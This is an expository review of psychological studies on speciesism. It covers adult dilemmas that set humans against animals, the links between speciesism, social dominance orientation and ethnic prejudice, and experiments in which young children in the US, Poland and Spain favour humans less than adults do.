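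A utilitarian who is not speciesist could still want stricter rules against harming humans. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* argues that there are good practical reasons for strict rules against harm, many of which apply only in human society. For example, if doctors could kill some patients to save others, people would stay away from hospitals, whereas pigs never hear about vaccine programmes. The vegetative patients do not rule out this explanation, because their relatives could hear about the policy, and so could anyone who might one day suffer brain damage.

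### Ties, lifespans and disbelief

In *How we value animals*, a thesis covering 18 studies, Caviola's (2019) central hypothesis was that people value animals less than humans primarily because of their species. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) more cautiously describe the preference for humans as partly but not entirely about species membership itself. Even this could be wrong if respondents were thinking of something other than species when they answered.

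Participants may not have believed that the chimpanzees and humans had equal mental abilities. *Humans first* checked this in the study of impaired humans by asking participants to rate each individual's mental capacity. Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people who rated a chimpanzee at least five points out of 100 below a human who was supposed to be its equal. The pattern stayed the same when they included these people, and also when they excluded those who doubted that chimpanzees could suffer as much. These checks make disbelief a less likely explanation, but participants could have set the slider to match the text without fully believing it. Participants might also have credited the humans with some special ability that the overall ratings missed, such as better moral judgment. The researchers think this unlikely because the text described several abilities and called the human and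 chimpanzee exactly equal.

Social ties might also explain the preference for humans. Caviola and colleagues asked 301 people to imagine the vaccine dilemma with their own brothers, strangers, their own dogs or unfamiliar dogs. Participants felt much closer to their own dogs than to strangers, but still rated killing one of their dogs to save five as more acceptable than killing one stranger to save five (4.22 against 3.04). Emotional distance therefore does not explain the weaker rules protecting animals. The result is weak evidence about rescue choices, because the one victim and the five beneficiaries were equally close to the participant, so affection was a reason both to spare the one and to save the five. None of the studies controlled for other people's grief either, so a participant may save the impaired human because she imagines a grieving mother.

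The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the 16 studies in the two papers equalised how long the victims would otherwise live. People may expect a human to lose more years than a chimpanzee. The cases with vegetative patients partly address this, because extra years without any experience are worth little to the patient, but people could still favour these patients because their families would mourn.

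Newer evidence suggests that these omissions may matter. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 163 British students to compare crimes against pairs of victims, which included a person, an orangutan, a dog and an ant. Some students compared painless killings, and others compared torture that the victims survived. All rated how much each victim could think and feel. For torture, the ratings of feeling predicted the students' condemnation, and whether the victim was human made no further difference. For killing, being human made a small difference beyond those ratings.

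The study had only one human victim, and it adjusted statistically for how participants perceived the victims' minds instead of varying those minds. The charity experiment by Caviola and colleagues also points the other way, because speciesism scores predicted donations that were meant to prevent pain, not death. But if Myers and colleagues are right, adults count equal suffering almost equally, and they give animals less weight because of species mainly when the harm is death. People would answer this way if they think human life is sacred, or if they are thinking about lost years and grieving families, which matter far more when a victim dies than when it survives. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that the human and the chimpanzee each have ten years left to live and no one to mourn them.

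## Are people who rank humans above animals also more prejudiced against other people?

The dilemma experiments show what most adults have in common, but adults also differ greatly in how readily they discount animals. Ryder modelled the word "speciesism" on "racism". If the two attitudes are psychologically alike, people who care least about animals should also tend to look down on foreigners or women. Psychologists have long known that people prejudiced against one human group tend to be prejudiced against others, a pattern they call generalized prejudice. If speciesism belongs to this pattern, it may have the same causes as racism and sexism, and whatever weakens those prejudices may weaken it too.

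### A shared support for hierarchy

Many psychologists trace generalized prejudice to social dominance orientation (SDO), a person's general support for some groups ranking above others. Questionnaires measure SDO with statements about human groups, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". People who agree with them tend to see life as a competition that the strong win, and on average they are more racist, sexist and homophobic.

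Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016), in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, extended this idea to animals with the Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model. They propose that someone who wants strong groups to rule weak ones will apply that preference to both immigrants and animals. On this account, ethnic prejudice and speciesism are correlated because support for hierarchy produces both.

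If SDO produces both attitudes, the link between ethnic prejudice and speciesism should almost vanish among people with the same SDO, just as the link between shoe size and vocabulary should almost vanish among children of the same age. To check this without finding people whose scores match exactly, researchers calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things when a third is held constant.

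Dhont and colleagues surveyed 118 psychology students in Belgium, 198 people in Britain (mostly students) and 573 white adults in the United States. Participants rated how they felt about groups such as immigrants and Muslims, and whether they approved of practices such as hunting, fur farming and testing cosmetics on animals. Ethnic prejudice and speciesism correlated in all three countries, at .32, .19 and .21. When the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation (SDO), the correlations fell to .13, 0 and .04, none of them statistically significant.

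When the researchers pooled these results with an earlier Canadian study, the correlation between ethnic prejudice and speciesism was .24. Social dominance orientation (SDO) correlated .43 with speciesism and .46 with ethnic prejudice. If SDO were the only connection between the two attitudes, they would correlate at about .43 × .46, or .20, which is most of the .24. These three correlations give a partial correlation of about .05 between ethnic prejudice and speciesism, controlling for SDO.

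SDO also remained clearly correlated with speciesism (.28 to .35) when Dhont and colleagues held ethnic prejudice constant, and with ethnic prejudice when they held speciesism constant. They take this as support for SDO as the common root of both prejudices. The pattern fits their model, but it follows from SDO having the strongest correlations of the three variables. People might instead adopt a belief in hierarchy to justify prejudices they already hold, and a survey taken at one time would give the same results. Some SDO statements also come close to expressing prejudice, so controlling for agreement with "some groups of people are simply inferior" removes part of the ethnic prejudice that the researchers were trying to explain.

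Even if SDO is the root, people high in SDO may not want to dominate animals for its own sake. Dhont and colleagues suggest they may oppose raising animals' status because it would also raise the status of human groups that people compare to animals. They cite a study by Milfont and Sibley, in which people high in SDO were more supportive of a new mine only when high-status groups would benefit from it. If speciesism works the same way, some of it is motivated by attitudes toward other people.

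### What else goes with speciesism?

Caviola and colleagues repeated the test by giving 242 Americans their Speciesism Scale and established questionnaires about prejudice and ideology. One questionnaire measured right-wing authoritarianism, which combines attachment to conventions and established authorities with hostility to people who defy them. Another measured system justification, the tendency to see existing society as fair. The table lists how each measure correlated with speciesism before and after the researchers held SDO constant.

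| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | With SDO held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | n/a |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| System justification | .25 | .15 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |

After controlling for SDO, the link with racism disappeared, as Dhont and colleagues would predict, but about half of the link with sexism remained. Gender may explain some of the remainder. Men scored almost a point higher than women on the Speciesism Scale (3.82 against 2.91), and if they also scored higher on sexism, the two would correlate even among people with the same SDO. Empathic concern, or how much people feel for others in trouble, had the strongest correlation with speciesism, and most of that correlation remained. SDO is therefore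 at most one of several causes. Its pooled correlation with speciesism is .43, so it accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in speciesism between people (.43²).

Authoritarianism correlated only weakly with speciesism (.14), and Dhont and colleagues found that it did not predict speciesism in any of their three countries once they controlled for SDO. Because authoritarian people tend to be attached to custom, this is evidence against conformity as the reason some people are more speciesist than others. People could still learn speciesism from their culture, because when nearly everyone accepts a custom, such as eating pigs, unconventional people mostly accept it too. Dhont and colleagues expect authoritarianism to matter more for disputed national traditions, such as bullfighting in Spain or whaling in Norway. In their British and American samples, it did predict agreement that the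 rise of vegetarianism threatens the country's customs.

Some researchers look for the roots of speciesism in personality. *People with dark personality traits show less concern for animal rights* (Dolan, 2025) describes two surveys, mostly of students, by Marija Branković, Janko Međedović and Anastasija Budžak. They measured the "Dark Tetrad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and sadism. Among the 369 participants in the first survey, those higher in psychopathy and sadism were more speciesist. In the second survey, of 234 people, SDO fully accounted for the link with psychopathy, and sadism no longer predicted speciesism once the researchers included the other measures. Less empathic participants were also more speciesist, but this is unsurprising because the empathy questions were about animals.

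Branković concludes that ideologies of superiority matter more than dark traits, and that people learn these ideologies and can unlearn them. Her surveys cannot show that people learn or unlearn them, since they did not measure anyone's views before and after learning. Dhont and colleagues cite better evidence from research which found that social dominance orientation (SDO) is fairly stable but falls over time when people have more contact with other groups. If SDO causes speciesism, such contact might also reduce speciesism, though they present this as an idea to test.

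### Forty-six countries and a Dutch panel

Most of these participants were students or online workers in a few Western countries. Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, used much broader samples. The first came from the European Values Survey of 2008, in which 56,759 people in 46 countries rated the statement "Humans were meant to rule over nature". They also picked from a list of 15 groups those they would not want as neighbours.

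People who did not want neighbours of another race agreed more strongly that humans should rule over nature, with an odds ratio of 1.28. If half of the people without this racial prejudice agreed with the statement, that ratio would mean that about 56 percent of those with it agreed. After Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religiosity and political orientation, the ratio was 1.22, or about 55 percent in the same example. Being religious was associated with a difference of almost the same size.

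Jaeger also counted how many of ten marginalized groups each person rejected, including immigrants, Muslims and gay people. An increase of one standard deviation in this count had an odds ratio of 1.14 (1.12 after controls). The odds ratio for racial prejudice was larger, but it compares people who rejected neighbours of another race with everyone else. Because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, the odds ratio for racial prejudice is at most about 1.13 per standard deviation. These data therefore do not single out racism, although Jaeger takes the larger figure as support for the view that speciesism is closest to racism.

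The statement about ruling over nature is also a rough measure of speciesism because it does not mention animals. Someone could agree with it while thinking of dams and farmland, or of the Book of Genesis.

The second sample, of 1,566 Dutch adults, has the opposite weakness. It includes 11 measures of people's thoughts, feelings and behavior regarding meat, but none measures whether they rank humans above animals in general. Jaeger measured prejudice with five questions about immigrants and people of foreign descent. All 11 meat measures correlated with prejudice in the expected direction, at between .08 and .22, and eight of the links remained after controlling for demographics and politics. For example, 59 percent of participants called themselves meat eaters, while most of the rest were trying to eat less meat. Each standard deviation increase in prejudice went with 29 percent higher odds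 of being a meat eater, which would raise the share from 59 to about 65 percent. More prejudiced people also ate meat about one more time every four weeks.

The three links that disappeared were with guilt about meat, the belief that intensive meat production is morally acceptable, and the belief that it is friendly to animals. Moral acceptability is the closest of the 11 measures to a moral judgement, so the loss of that link counts somewhat against the idea of a shared prejudice. The links with how much meat people eat may partly reflect tastes and habits that more prejudiced people happen to have.

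### Does the human-animal divide make prejudice possible?

Costello and Hodson reverse part of the explanation in their Interspecies Model of Prejudice. They start from the belief that humans are fundamentally different from animals and superior to them. People who hold this belief can demean other people by likening them to animals. Racists have compared Black people to apes and Jews to rats, and these insults would have little force if people gave apes and rats high moral status. On this account, ranking humans above animals helps cause prejudice by making it possible to dehumanize people, or treat them as less than human and so less worthy of moral concern.

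The two models make different predictions about what would happen if a campaign convinced people that animals are much more like humans than they had thought, without changing their support for hierarchy. Costello and Hodson would expect prejudice against people to fall, and in some experiments reading about such similarities did reduce prejudice against immigrants. If SDO is the only link between the two attitudes, prejudice against people should not change.

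The partial correlations seem to favour Dhont and colleagues. If belief in the human-animal divide produced prejudice by itself, more speciesist people should have been more prejudiced than others with the same level of SDO, and they hardly were. But the belief could still help make dehumanization possible. Nearly everyone ranks rats below humans, so anyone can use "rat" as an insult, but people high in SDO may have more reason to. A belief that almost everyone holds cannot explain why some people are more prejudiced than others. The two models, both co-authored by Hodson, are therefore compatible.

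It is less clear how much the human-animal divide contributes to prejudice against other people. People who call others animals usually know that those others are human. Persecutors humiliate their victims and accuse them of crimes, which would make no sense if they thought the victims were actually rats. Hatred of people as people may explain much of what looks like dehumanization, and raising the status of animals would do little to reduce that hatred.

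### Politics and survey habits

Shared politics could produce the same correlations without any common psychological root. Animal rights and opposition to racism are both mostly causes of the left, so people may adopt both views from their political side. The questionnaires may strengthen this effect. For example, the racism scale that Caviola and colleagues used includes the statement that Black people are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights", which is a political opinion as well as a prejudiced one.

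In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) found that conservatives gave humans a larger share of their moral concern than liberals did. The standardized effect was .34 in one study but only .13 in another, after the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. Dhont and colleagues also found that American conservatives were more speciesist, even with social dominance orientation (SDO) and authoritarianism held constant. They suggest that labeling animal rights as left-wing may be enough to make conservatives oppose them and liberals support them. Differences that arose this way would be learned and local, and could change if the parties switched sides on the issue.

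Still, politics probably does not explain the whole link. The link Jaeger found remained after controlling for where people placed themselves between left and right, along with five other variables, and the odds ratio fell only from 1.28 to 1.22. Left-right placement is a crude control, because "left" does not mean the same thing in Russia as in France, but if the link were entirely political, the odds ratio should have fallen further.

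The correlations could also come from how people answer surveys. Jaeger (2023), in an earlier version of *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, warned that people who want to appear moral may understate both their speciesism and their racism, making the two seem more closely linked than they are. Two features of the published studies reduce this worry. The Dutch participants answered the questions about immigrants eight months before those about meat, so a passing mood cannot explain the link. And in the European survey, rejecting neighbours from groups that are not usually marginalized, such as heavy drinkers and political extremists, had no reliable link with the belief that humans should rule over nature. That link should have appeared too if some people were harsher in all their answers. But neither feature rules out Jaeger's concern, because a lasting wish to look good could affect answers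 eight months apart, and people know it looks worse to reject immigrants than to reject heavy drinkers.

### People who put nature before other people

The pooled correlation between ethnic prejudice and speciesism is .24, so there are many exceptions. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of people with above-average ethnic prejudice are also above average in speciesism. Jaeger acknowledges that prejudice against people is probably not among the best predictors of how someone regards animals.

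Some of the exceptions value animals above certain groups of people. In three studies with 985 participants in total, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021, *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*) found that over a third gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to people from stigmatized groups. These "tree-huggers" had no more moral concern overall than the "human-lovers" who ranked the two the other way. They credited animals with more mental capacity than the human-lovers did, and stigmatized people with less, so they were more inclined to dehumanize people.

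This is hard to reconcile with the claim that concern for animals and concern for people always rise together. However, the method exaggerates the contrast, because Rottman and colleagues sorted participants by which side they valued more. If the two groups have the same total concern, the one that gives more to nature must give less to people. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond American samples, using surveys of 640,178 people from 86 nationally representative samples and 7,443 students. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature. People who put nature first were somewhat more biased against other groups, but Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

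People who value nature can still be speciesist. Someone can love forests and whales and still eat factory-farmed chicken every day, and a person who would save a rare tiger before a stranger gives great weight to species. But the results show that people who oppose one kind of ranking do not necessarily oppose others.

### From "correlated with prejudice" to "is a prejudice"

Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a psychological prejudice analogous to racism and sexism. They argue this partly from a textbook that defines prejudice as any attitude, emotion or behaviour towards members of a group that implies some negativity towards the group. Speciesism fits this definition because most people think pigs matter less than dogs, feel disgust at rats, and treat pigs and rats accordingly. But contempt for serial killers fits it too. Calling speciesism a prejudice in this sense is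 reasonable, as long as nobody takes the word in its everyday sense, which implies unfairness.

Their other argument is that if speciesism is a prejudice, it should correlate with other prejudices and have the same roots, and it does. This is some evidence, since the prediction could have failed. But an attitude can pass this test without being a prejudice, because it can appeal to prejudiced people for bad reasons and still appeal to others for good ones. Political conservatism also passes the test. Dhont and colleagues cite research in the United States, Sweden and Israel in which racism correlated with conservatism, and the link largely disappeared when the researchers took SDO into account. Few psychologists would infer that conservatism is itself a prejudice.

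Laypeople also associate speciesism with other prejudices. In *Speciesism, generalized prejudice and perceptions of prejudiced others* (2019), Everett, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to judge people with high or low levels of speciesism, racism, sexism or homophobia. Participants disliked the speciesists, as they did the racists, and expected them to support hierarchy and to be prejudiced in other ways. According to Faunalytics' *Prejudice And Speciesism Becoming More Recognizable*, they also gave speciesists less money when dividing up part of their pay. These judgements roughly match the correlations. But most participants probably favour humans over animals themselves, so they may have been reacting to callousness, such as the view that humans may use animals however they want, instead of to the belief that humans matter more. Their judgements may not apply to people who would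 simply save a human before an animal.

Piazza objects that five of the six statements on the Speciesism Scale concern how humans may use animals, and the questionnaires that Dhont and colleagues used were mostly about such practices too. It would not be surprising if people who like hierarchy approve of using animals. Many of the adults in the rescue experiments seemed to favour humans out of loyalty, without thinking that humans matter more in themselves, and that loyalty may have little to do with SDO. The correlations are therefore better evidence about why some people accept harming animals than about why nearly everyone would save a human first.

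Even if speciesism and racism had exactly the same psychology, that would not settle whether favouring humans is wrong. According to *The Speciesism Debate* (2019), Bernard Williams defended favouring humans on the ground that being human is a morally relevant property. Shelly Kagan has explored another view, "personism", on which persons matter more than other beings. He argues that unless personism counts as speciesist, most people are not speciesists. Neither view depends on whether speciesists also tend to be prejudiced against other people.

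Finding no correlation would not have settled whether speciesism is a prejudice either. If everyone in a society approved of slavery equally, their approval would not correlate with any other attitude, but it would still be a prejudice.

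## Do young children put humans before animals?

Young children have had less time than adults to absorb the attitudes around them, so comparing the two may help show where adults' preference for humans comes from. Psychologists have given the same dilemmas to children and adults in the United States, Poland and Spain. In all three countries, most adults put a human before an animal, and children did so much less often.

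Many philosophers and psychologists had expected the moral circle, the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral concern, to start out narrow and widen as a child grows up. Wilks and Caviola knew of only two studies that had systematically examined how children's concern for animals and humans develops. In one, children aged four to ten thought that hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child, but that giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. In the other, children of the same ages cared most about humans. Neither study made the children choose whom to save, so they didn't have to rank humans against animals.

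### One human or one dog

Wilks and Caviola compared 207 children aged five to nine with 222 adults, all in the United States. Trained assistants took the children through the questions on an iPad in a laboratory, a museum, schools, parks and festivals. The adults read the same questions online by themselves. Everyone first practised by choosing whether to save one bike or ten pens. The assistant told each child what their answer meant, for example that the bike would be safe but the pens would not, and let the child change it.

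Each participant made 18 choices in random order and could always answer "can't decide". Seven choices set one human against one, two, ten or 100 dogs, or one dog against two, ten or 100 humans. Seven more used pigs instead of dogs, and the other four were control questions. The choices between one human and one animal are the easiest to interpret because the numbers are equal.

| Choice | Participants | Save the human | Save the animal | Can't decide |
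|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

The children put humans before pigs, though less consistently than adults did, and barely put humans before dogs. The gap between children and adults widened as the number of animals increased. Given a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 71 percent of children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of adults saved the human.

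About six in ten adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs, although Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that "almost all adults" chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. The abstract also gives the number of participants as 622, which counts everyone the researchers recruited for two studies, but they analysed the answers of only 554.

Other summaries understate children's preference for humans. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, the American children were as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans. That is roughly true of dogs, but three times as many children saved the human as saved the pig. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026) are more careful, writing in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals* that children appear to have a "more inclusive perspective" on animals than adults do.

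### From seven choices to one score

Wilks and Caviola combined each person's seven answers about dogs into one bias score, and did the same for pigs. Each dilemma is worth log₂(2x) points, where x is the larger of its two numbers. This gives 1 point when x is 1, 4.32 points when x is 10 and 7.64 points when x is 100. They chose this formula so that dilemmas with larger numbers would count for more without dominating the score.

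Participants gain the points for saving one human over an equal or larger number of animals, and lose them for saving one animal over an equal or larger number of humans. Saving the larger group scores zero, and "can't decide" scores halfway between the two possible answers. Someone who always saves the human therefore gets the maximum score, 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96, and someone who always saves the dog gets −14.96.

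A seven-year-old girl who likes dogs but likes people slightly more might score 2. She would earn 1 point for saving one human over one dog, and 1 of a possible 2 points for being unable to decide between one human and two dogs. She would earn nothing for saving ten or 100 dogs over one human, or for saving the humans when they outnumber the dogs. If she valued one human at somewhere between ten and 100 dogs, she would earn all the points except those for saving one human over 100 dogs, and her score would be 7.32.

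The American children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, and the adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. The children's average for dogs could easily differ from zero by chance, but the other three averages are clearly above zero.

The adults' average for dogs probably combines two groups with very different scores. If the 61 percent who saved one human over 100 dogs also saved the human in every other dilemma, they would all have scored 14.96 and contributed 9.13 of the average's 9.89 points. The other 39 percent would then have averaged only about 2, much like the imaginary girl. If some of the 61 percent wavered in other dilemmas, the 39 percent must have averaged somewhat more, but the split would be similar. Adults seem to differ from children mainly because most adults value one human life above any number of dogs in the dilemmas.

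A score of zero is also ambiguous. Wilks and Caviola interpret it as giving humans and dogs the same moral status, which fits a child who always saves the larger group and can't decide when the numbers are equal. But a child who answers "can't decide" to everything also scores zero, and a child who answers at random scores zero on average.

### Did the children understand the choices?

A five-year-old might point at whichever picture has more things in it. To catch this, Wilks and Caviola also asked the children whether to save one human or ten plates, and one human or ten worms. They excluded the 28 children who answered both control questions wrongly. The results were much the same when they excluded every child who had failed either question, which left 169 children. Pointing at the larger group also cannot explain the choices between one human and one dog.

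The children probably weren't answering at random either. Random answers would have produced the same average for dogs as for pigs, but the children's scores for the two animals differed by more than four points.

Children's and adults' ratings also showed about the same differences between humans, dogs and pigs in intelligence and in the capacity to feel pain, sadness and fear. A belief that dogs are nearly as clever as people therefore does not explain why children chose to save dogs.

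The difference in settings is harder to dismiss. The children answered in front of a friendly adult, while the adults answered alone at a computer for 40 cents. A child may want to seem kind in front of a stranger, and an adult paid to finish a survey may fall back on a simple rule, such as "people first". Either effect would widen the gap between children and adults.

### What would a person who always does right choose?

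Children may also save dogs while believing that they ought to save the human. To test this, Wilks and Caviola repeated the dilemmas with a new group of 61 children aged seven to nine and 64 adults. This time they introduced "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, and asked which boat he would save.

The children averaged 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, and the adults averaged 10.66 and 12.02. The children now favoured humans over dogs by more than chance would explain, but most of them still thought that Mr. X would save several dogs rather than one human.

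The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, reported that children's own preferences may not match what they think is right, or what they think adults believe is right. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The children's score for dogs was only 1.5 points higher than in the first version, and individual children's scores typically differed from the average by six points or more, so the increase could be due to chance. The new group also had no five- or six-year-olds.

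More importantly, the children's answers were far from the adults'. If children of seven to nine had already learned that a good person puts humans first, they would have expected Mr. X to save the human, even if they didn't want to do so themselves. Most did not expect this, so these children had not yet accepted putting humans first as a rule of good behaviour.

### Toy trains and snacks in Poland

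Wilks and Caviola then worked with psychologists in Poland to test whether the age gap was specific to scenarios involving boats, to pigs or to Americans. They tested 170 children aged six to nine from towns in Silesia, all of whom attended Catholic religion classes at school, and 178 Polish adults online. They expected Poles to favour humans more than Americans do, partly because of Catholic teaching that animals are there for people to use.

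The children saw a toy version of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway train. LEGO figures stood at the ends of two tracks, people on one and dogs or chimpanzees on the other, and the child showed the researcher where the train should go. The largest group had 50 figures because 100 would not fit, so the maximum score was 13.96. The researchers describe this as a choice about whom to harm, whereas the boats were a choice about whom to save. The difference is small in practice, because these children just picked a track, while in the usual trolley problem the train is already heading towards one group and a person has to redirect it.

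Eighty-three percent of Polish adults saved one human over one dog, compared with 58 percent of children. For chimpanzees the figures were 89 and 72 percent. The average bias scores for dogs were 7.34 among adults and 2.18 among children, and for chimpanzees they were 8.01 and 4.38. All four averages were clearly above zero, so Polish children favoured humans over dogs, though only slightly.

On this question, at least, Polish and American children look almost the same once undecided answers are set aside. Although 58 percent of the Polish children saved the human and 35 percent of the American children did, more than a third of the American children answered "can't decide." Only one Polish child ever gave that answer, probably because no LEGO figure stood for it. Among the American children who made a choice, 56 percent saved the human.

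The gap between children and adults was smaller in Poland. For dogs, it was 37 percent of the maximum score, compared with 65 percent in the United States. The Polish adults were younger, with an average age of 26 versus 37, and older adults in both countries favoured humans somewhat more. But in the American sample, being 11 years older corresponded to little more than one point, so age cannot explain most of the difference between the countries. The adults in the main Polish comparison also had no "can't decide" button, but another Polish group that had one showed the same pattern.

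The researchers excluded 42 of the 212 Polish children they recruited, about one in five, for failing the control questions or leaving answers out. The control questions were like the American ones (would you save ten plates over one person?), so most of the excluded children probably did not understand the task. But excluding them means the results describe the children who found the task easiest.

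The Polish participants also chose who should get a snack: a person, a dog or a chimpanzee, all of whom loved it. Seventy-one percent of children chose the dog, 16 percent the person and 13 percent the chimpanzee. Most adults also chose the dog (61 percent), but more of them chose the person (29 percent). The researchers present this difference as evidence that children also value animals more when they hand out benefits. However, the same adults who would send a train into a dog to save a person gave the dog the snack, so their answers can hardly measure whom they think matters more. They may have chosen the dog because people enjoy feeding dogs, or because a dog can't buy its own food.

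American children who had contact with dogs showed a much weaker preference for humans, but such contact made no detectable difference in Poland. The Polish analysis combined contact with dogs and having seen a chimpanzee, which may have obscured the effect. The American evidence is also mixed. Adults who had regular contact with dogs favoured humans over dogs less than other adults did (9.10 against 11.83), but the effect was only about half as large as in children. Among the children who judged Mr. X, those with dogs favoured humans over pigs slightly more than the others did, though this difference could be due to chance. Having a dog at home may make children care more about dogs, but these studies do not show that it makes them care more about animals in general.

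### Monkeys and people of equal intelligence

Children could favour humans less than adults do because they give less weight to species, which would make them less speciesist, or because they give less weight to intelligence. The boat and train scenarios cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the humans in them were always more intelligent than the animals.

Caviola and colleagues designed the snowfall story in *Becoming Speciesist* to separate species from intelligence. The snow had made some people and some monkeys "really smart", able to speak, solve hard puzzles and plan, and had left others unable to do any of this. A picture showed the clever ones in one colour and the less clever ones in another. People and monkeys of the same colour were equally clever, and all the characters felt emotions and pain equally. Participants had to answer four questions about the story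 before continuing. The researchers corrected them once and excluded anyone who repeated a mistake.

The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were aged six to ten. Each participant chose between two sinking boats, each carrying one individual. The table gives the average answer, where 1 would mean that everyone saved the person, −1 that everyone saved the monkey, and 0 an even balance.

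| Who is in the boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, less clever monkey | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Clever person, clever monkey | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Less clever person, less clever monkey | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Less clever person, clever monkey | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any person | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.45 |

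When the person and the monkey were equally clever, adults in both countries strongly favoured the person, while the children were close to evenly balanced between the two. The difference between the age groups therefore cannot be explained only by children caring less about intelligence.

Averaging over the four combinations of clever and less clever people and monkeys gives a rough estimate of how much species counts on its own. People and monkeys are each clever in half of the combinations, so intelligence should roughly cancel out. The average is 0.53 for American adults and 0.51 for Spanish adults, but about zero for American children and 0.12 for Spanish children. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist than adults, and on this evidence the difference is large.

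Spanish children favoured the cleverer of two people, and the cleverer of two monkeys, about as much as Spanish adults did, but American children did not reliably favour the cleverer one in either case. The American children were younger, with an average age of 6.7 against 8.5, and heard the story over a video call, so the difference may have nothing to do with country. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from it. Still, American children may care less than adults about both species and intelligence.

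Adults may also have found the story harder to accept than children did. Children are used to talking animals from cartoons, while adults may have assumed that the monkey was not really as clever as the person, and saved the person for that reason. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between American children and adults was widest when the person was clever and the monkey was not, a case that requires no belief in magic.

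In the United States, an assistant read the story to the children over Zoom, while the adults read it by themselves online. In Spain, the researchers tested both age groups in person, in parks and at a primary school, and still found a gap between adults and children, though a smaller one. When the person was cleverer than the monkey, adults and children differed by 1.22 standard deviations in the United States and 0.60 in Spain. Some of the American gap may therefore come from testing children and adults differently, although the Spanish children were also older.

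The researchers excluded 17 of the 75 American children, nine of them because a parent interfered, and 27 of the 121 Spanish children. Caviola and colleagues report in their supplementary materials that the overall pattern was the same when they put back the children who had misunderstood the story or the control question.

Puzzlingly, the supplementary materials also show that children did not score as less speciesist than adults on the Speciesism Scale, which participants answered after the dilemmas. Out of a maximum of 42, American children averaged 16.6 and adults 16.0. Spanish children averaged 15.6 and adults 13.0, a statistically significant difference. The scores predicted which adults would save the person, but not which children would.

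Perhaps children of this age find the statements too abstract, or tend to agree with whatever an adult asks them. Agreement counts as speciesist on five of the six statements, so a child who agrees with everything gets a high score. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes a British study in which children aged nine to eleven scored lower than adults on a standard measure of speciesism, so slightly older children may be better able to answer such questions. For six-year-olds, the choice between two boats is better evidence because it is much easier to understand than a statement about morality. But the claim that young children are less speciesist than adults currently depends on one kind of question.

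### One person against five monkeys

In Spain, Caviola and colleagues added dilemmas with one person in one boat and five monkeys in the other. The gap between children and adults shrank and was not statistically significant in any of the four versions. The added dilemmas should have made the gap more obvious, because in the earlier boat study children switched to choosing the animals as the number of animals grew, and most adults did not.

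Most of the change came from the adults. In the realistic version, where the person was clever and the monkeys were not, the adults' average fell from 0.71 with one monkey to 0.15 with five, while the children's fell from 0.27 to 0.04. In the other three versions, the adults' averages ranged from an even balance to a modest preference for the monkeys (−0.01 to −0.24), and the children favoured the monkeys more strongly (−0.24 to −0.48).

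Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that adults cared more about numbers, so their wish to save more lives might have cancelled out their wish to save the human. Given a choice between one clever person and five less clever people, Spanish adults tended to save the five (an average of 0.53 in favour of the five, on the same scale), while the children showed no reliable preference (0.17). But the researchers point out that this explanation fits poorly with the earlier American study, in which the children followed the numbers and most adults ignored them.

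Real differences between children and adults may also have gone undetected. Children favoured the monkeys more than adults did in all four versions, by between 0.12 and 0.27 standard deviations. If the true gap were 0.25, a study with 185 people would find it statistically significant only about 40 percent of the time. The results therefore do not show that children and adults agree when there are five monkeys, only that the gap is smaller than when there is one. They also show that Spanish adults will give up a human for a few monkeys much more readily than American adults will for 100 dogs.

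### Does the preference grow between five and ten?

Wilks and Caviola had predicted, in a plan they published before collecting the data, that children would favour humans more as they got older. They based this on *The developmental origins of moral concern* (2018), in which Neldner and colleagues asked children how much they cared about a range of people, animals and things. Total concern did not change with age, but older children were less willing to leave anything out of their moral circle entirely. They also tended to place more humans at its centre and animals nearer the edge.

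Results from the boat dilemmas did not support the prediction. Among the American children, age correlated at .12 with the bias score for dogs and .04 with the score for pigs, and chance could explain both correlations. The children who judged Mr. X and the Polish children also showed no clear trend with age.

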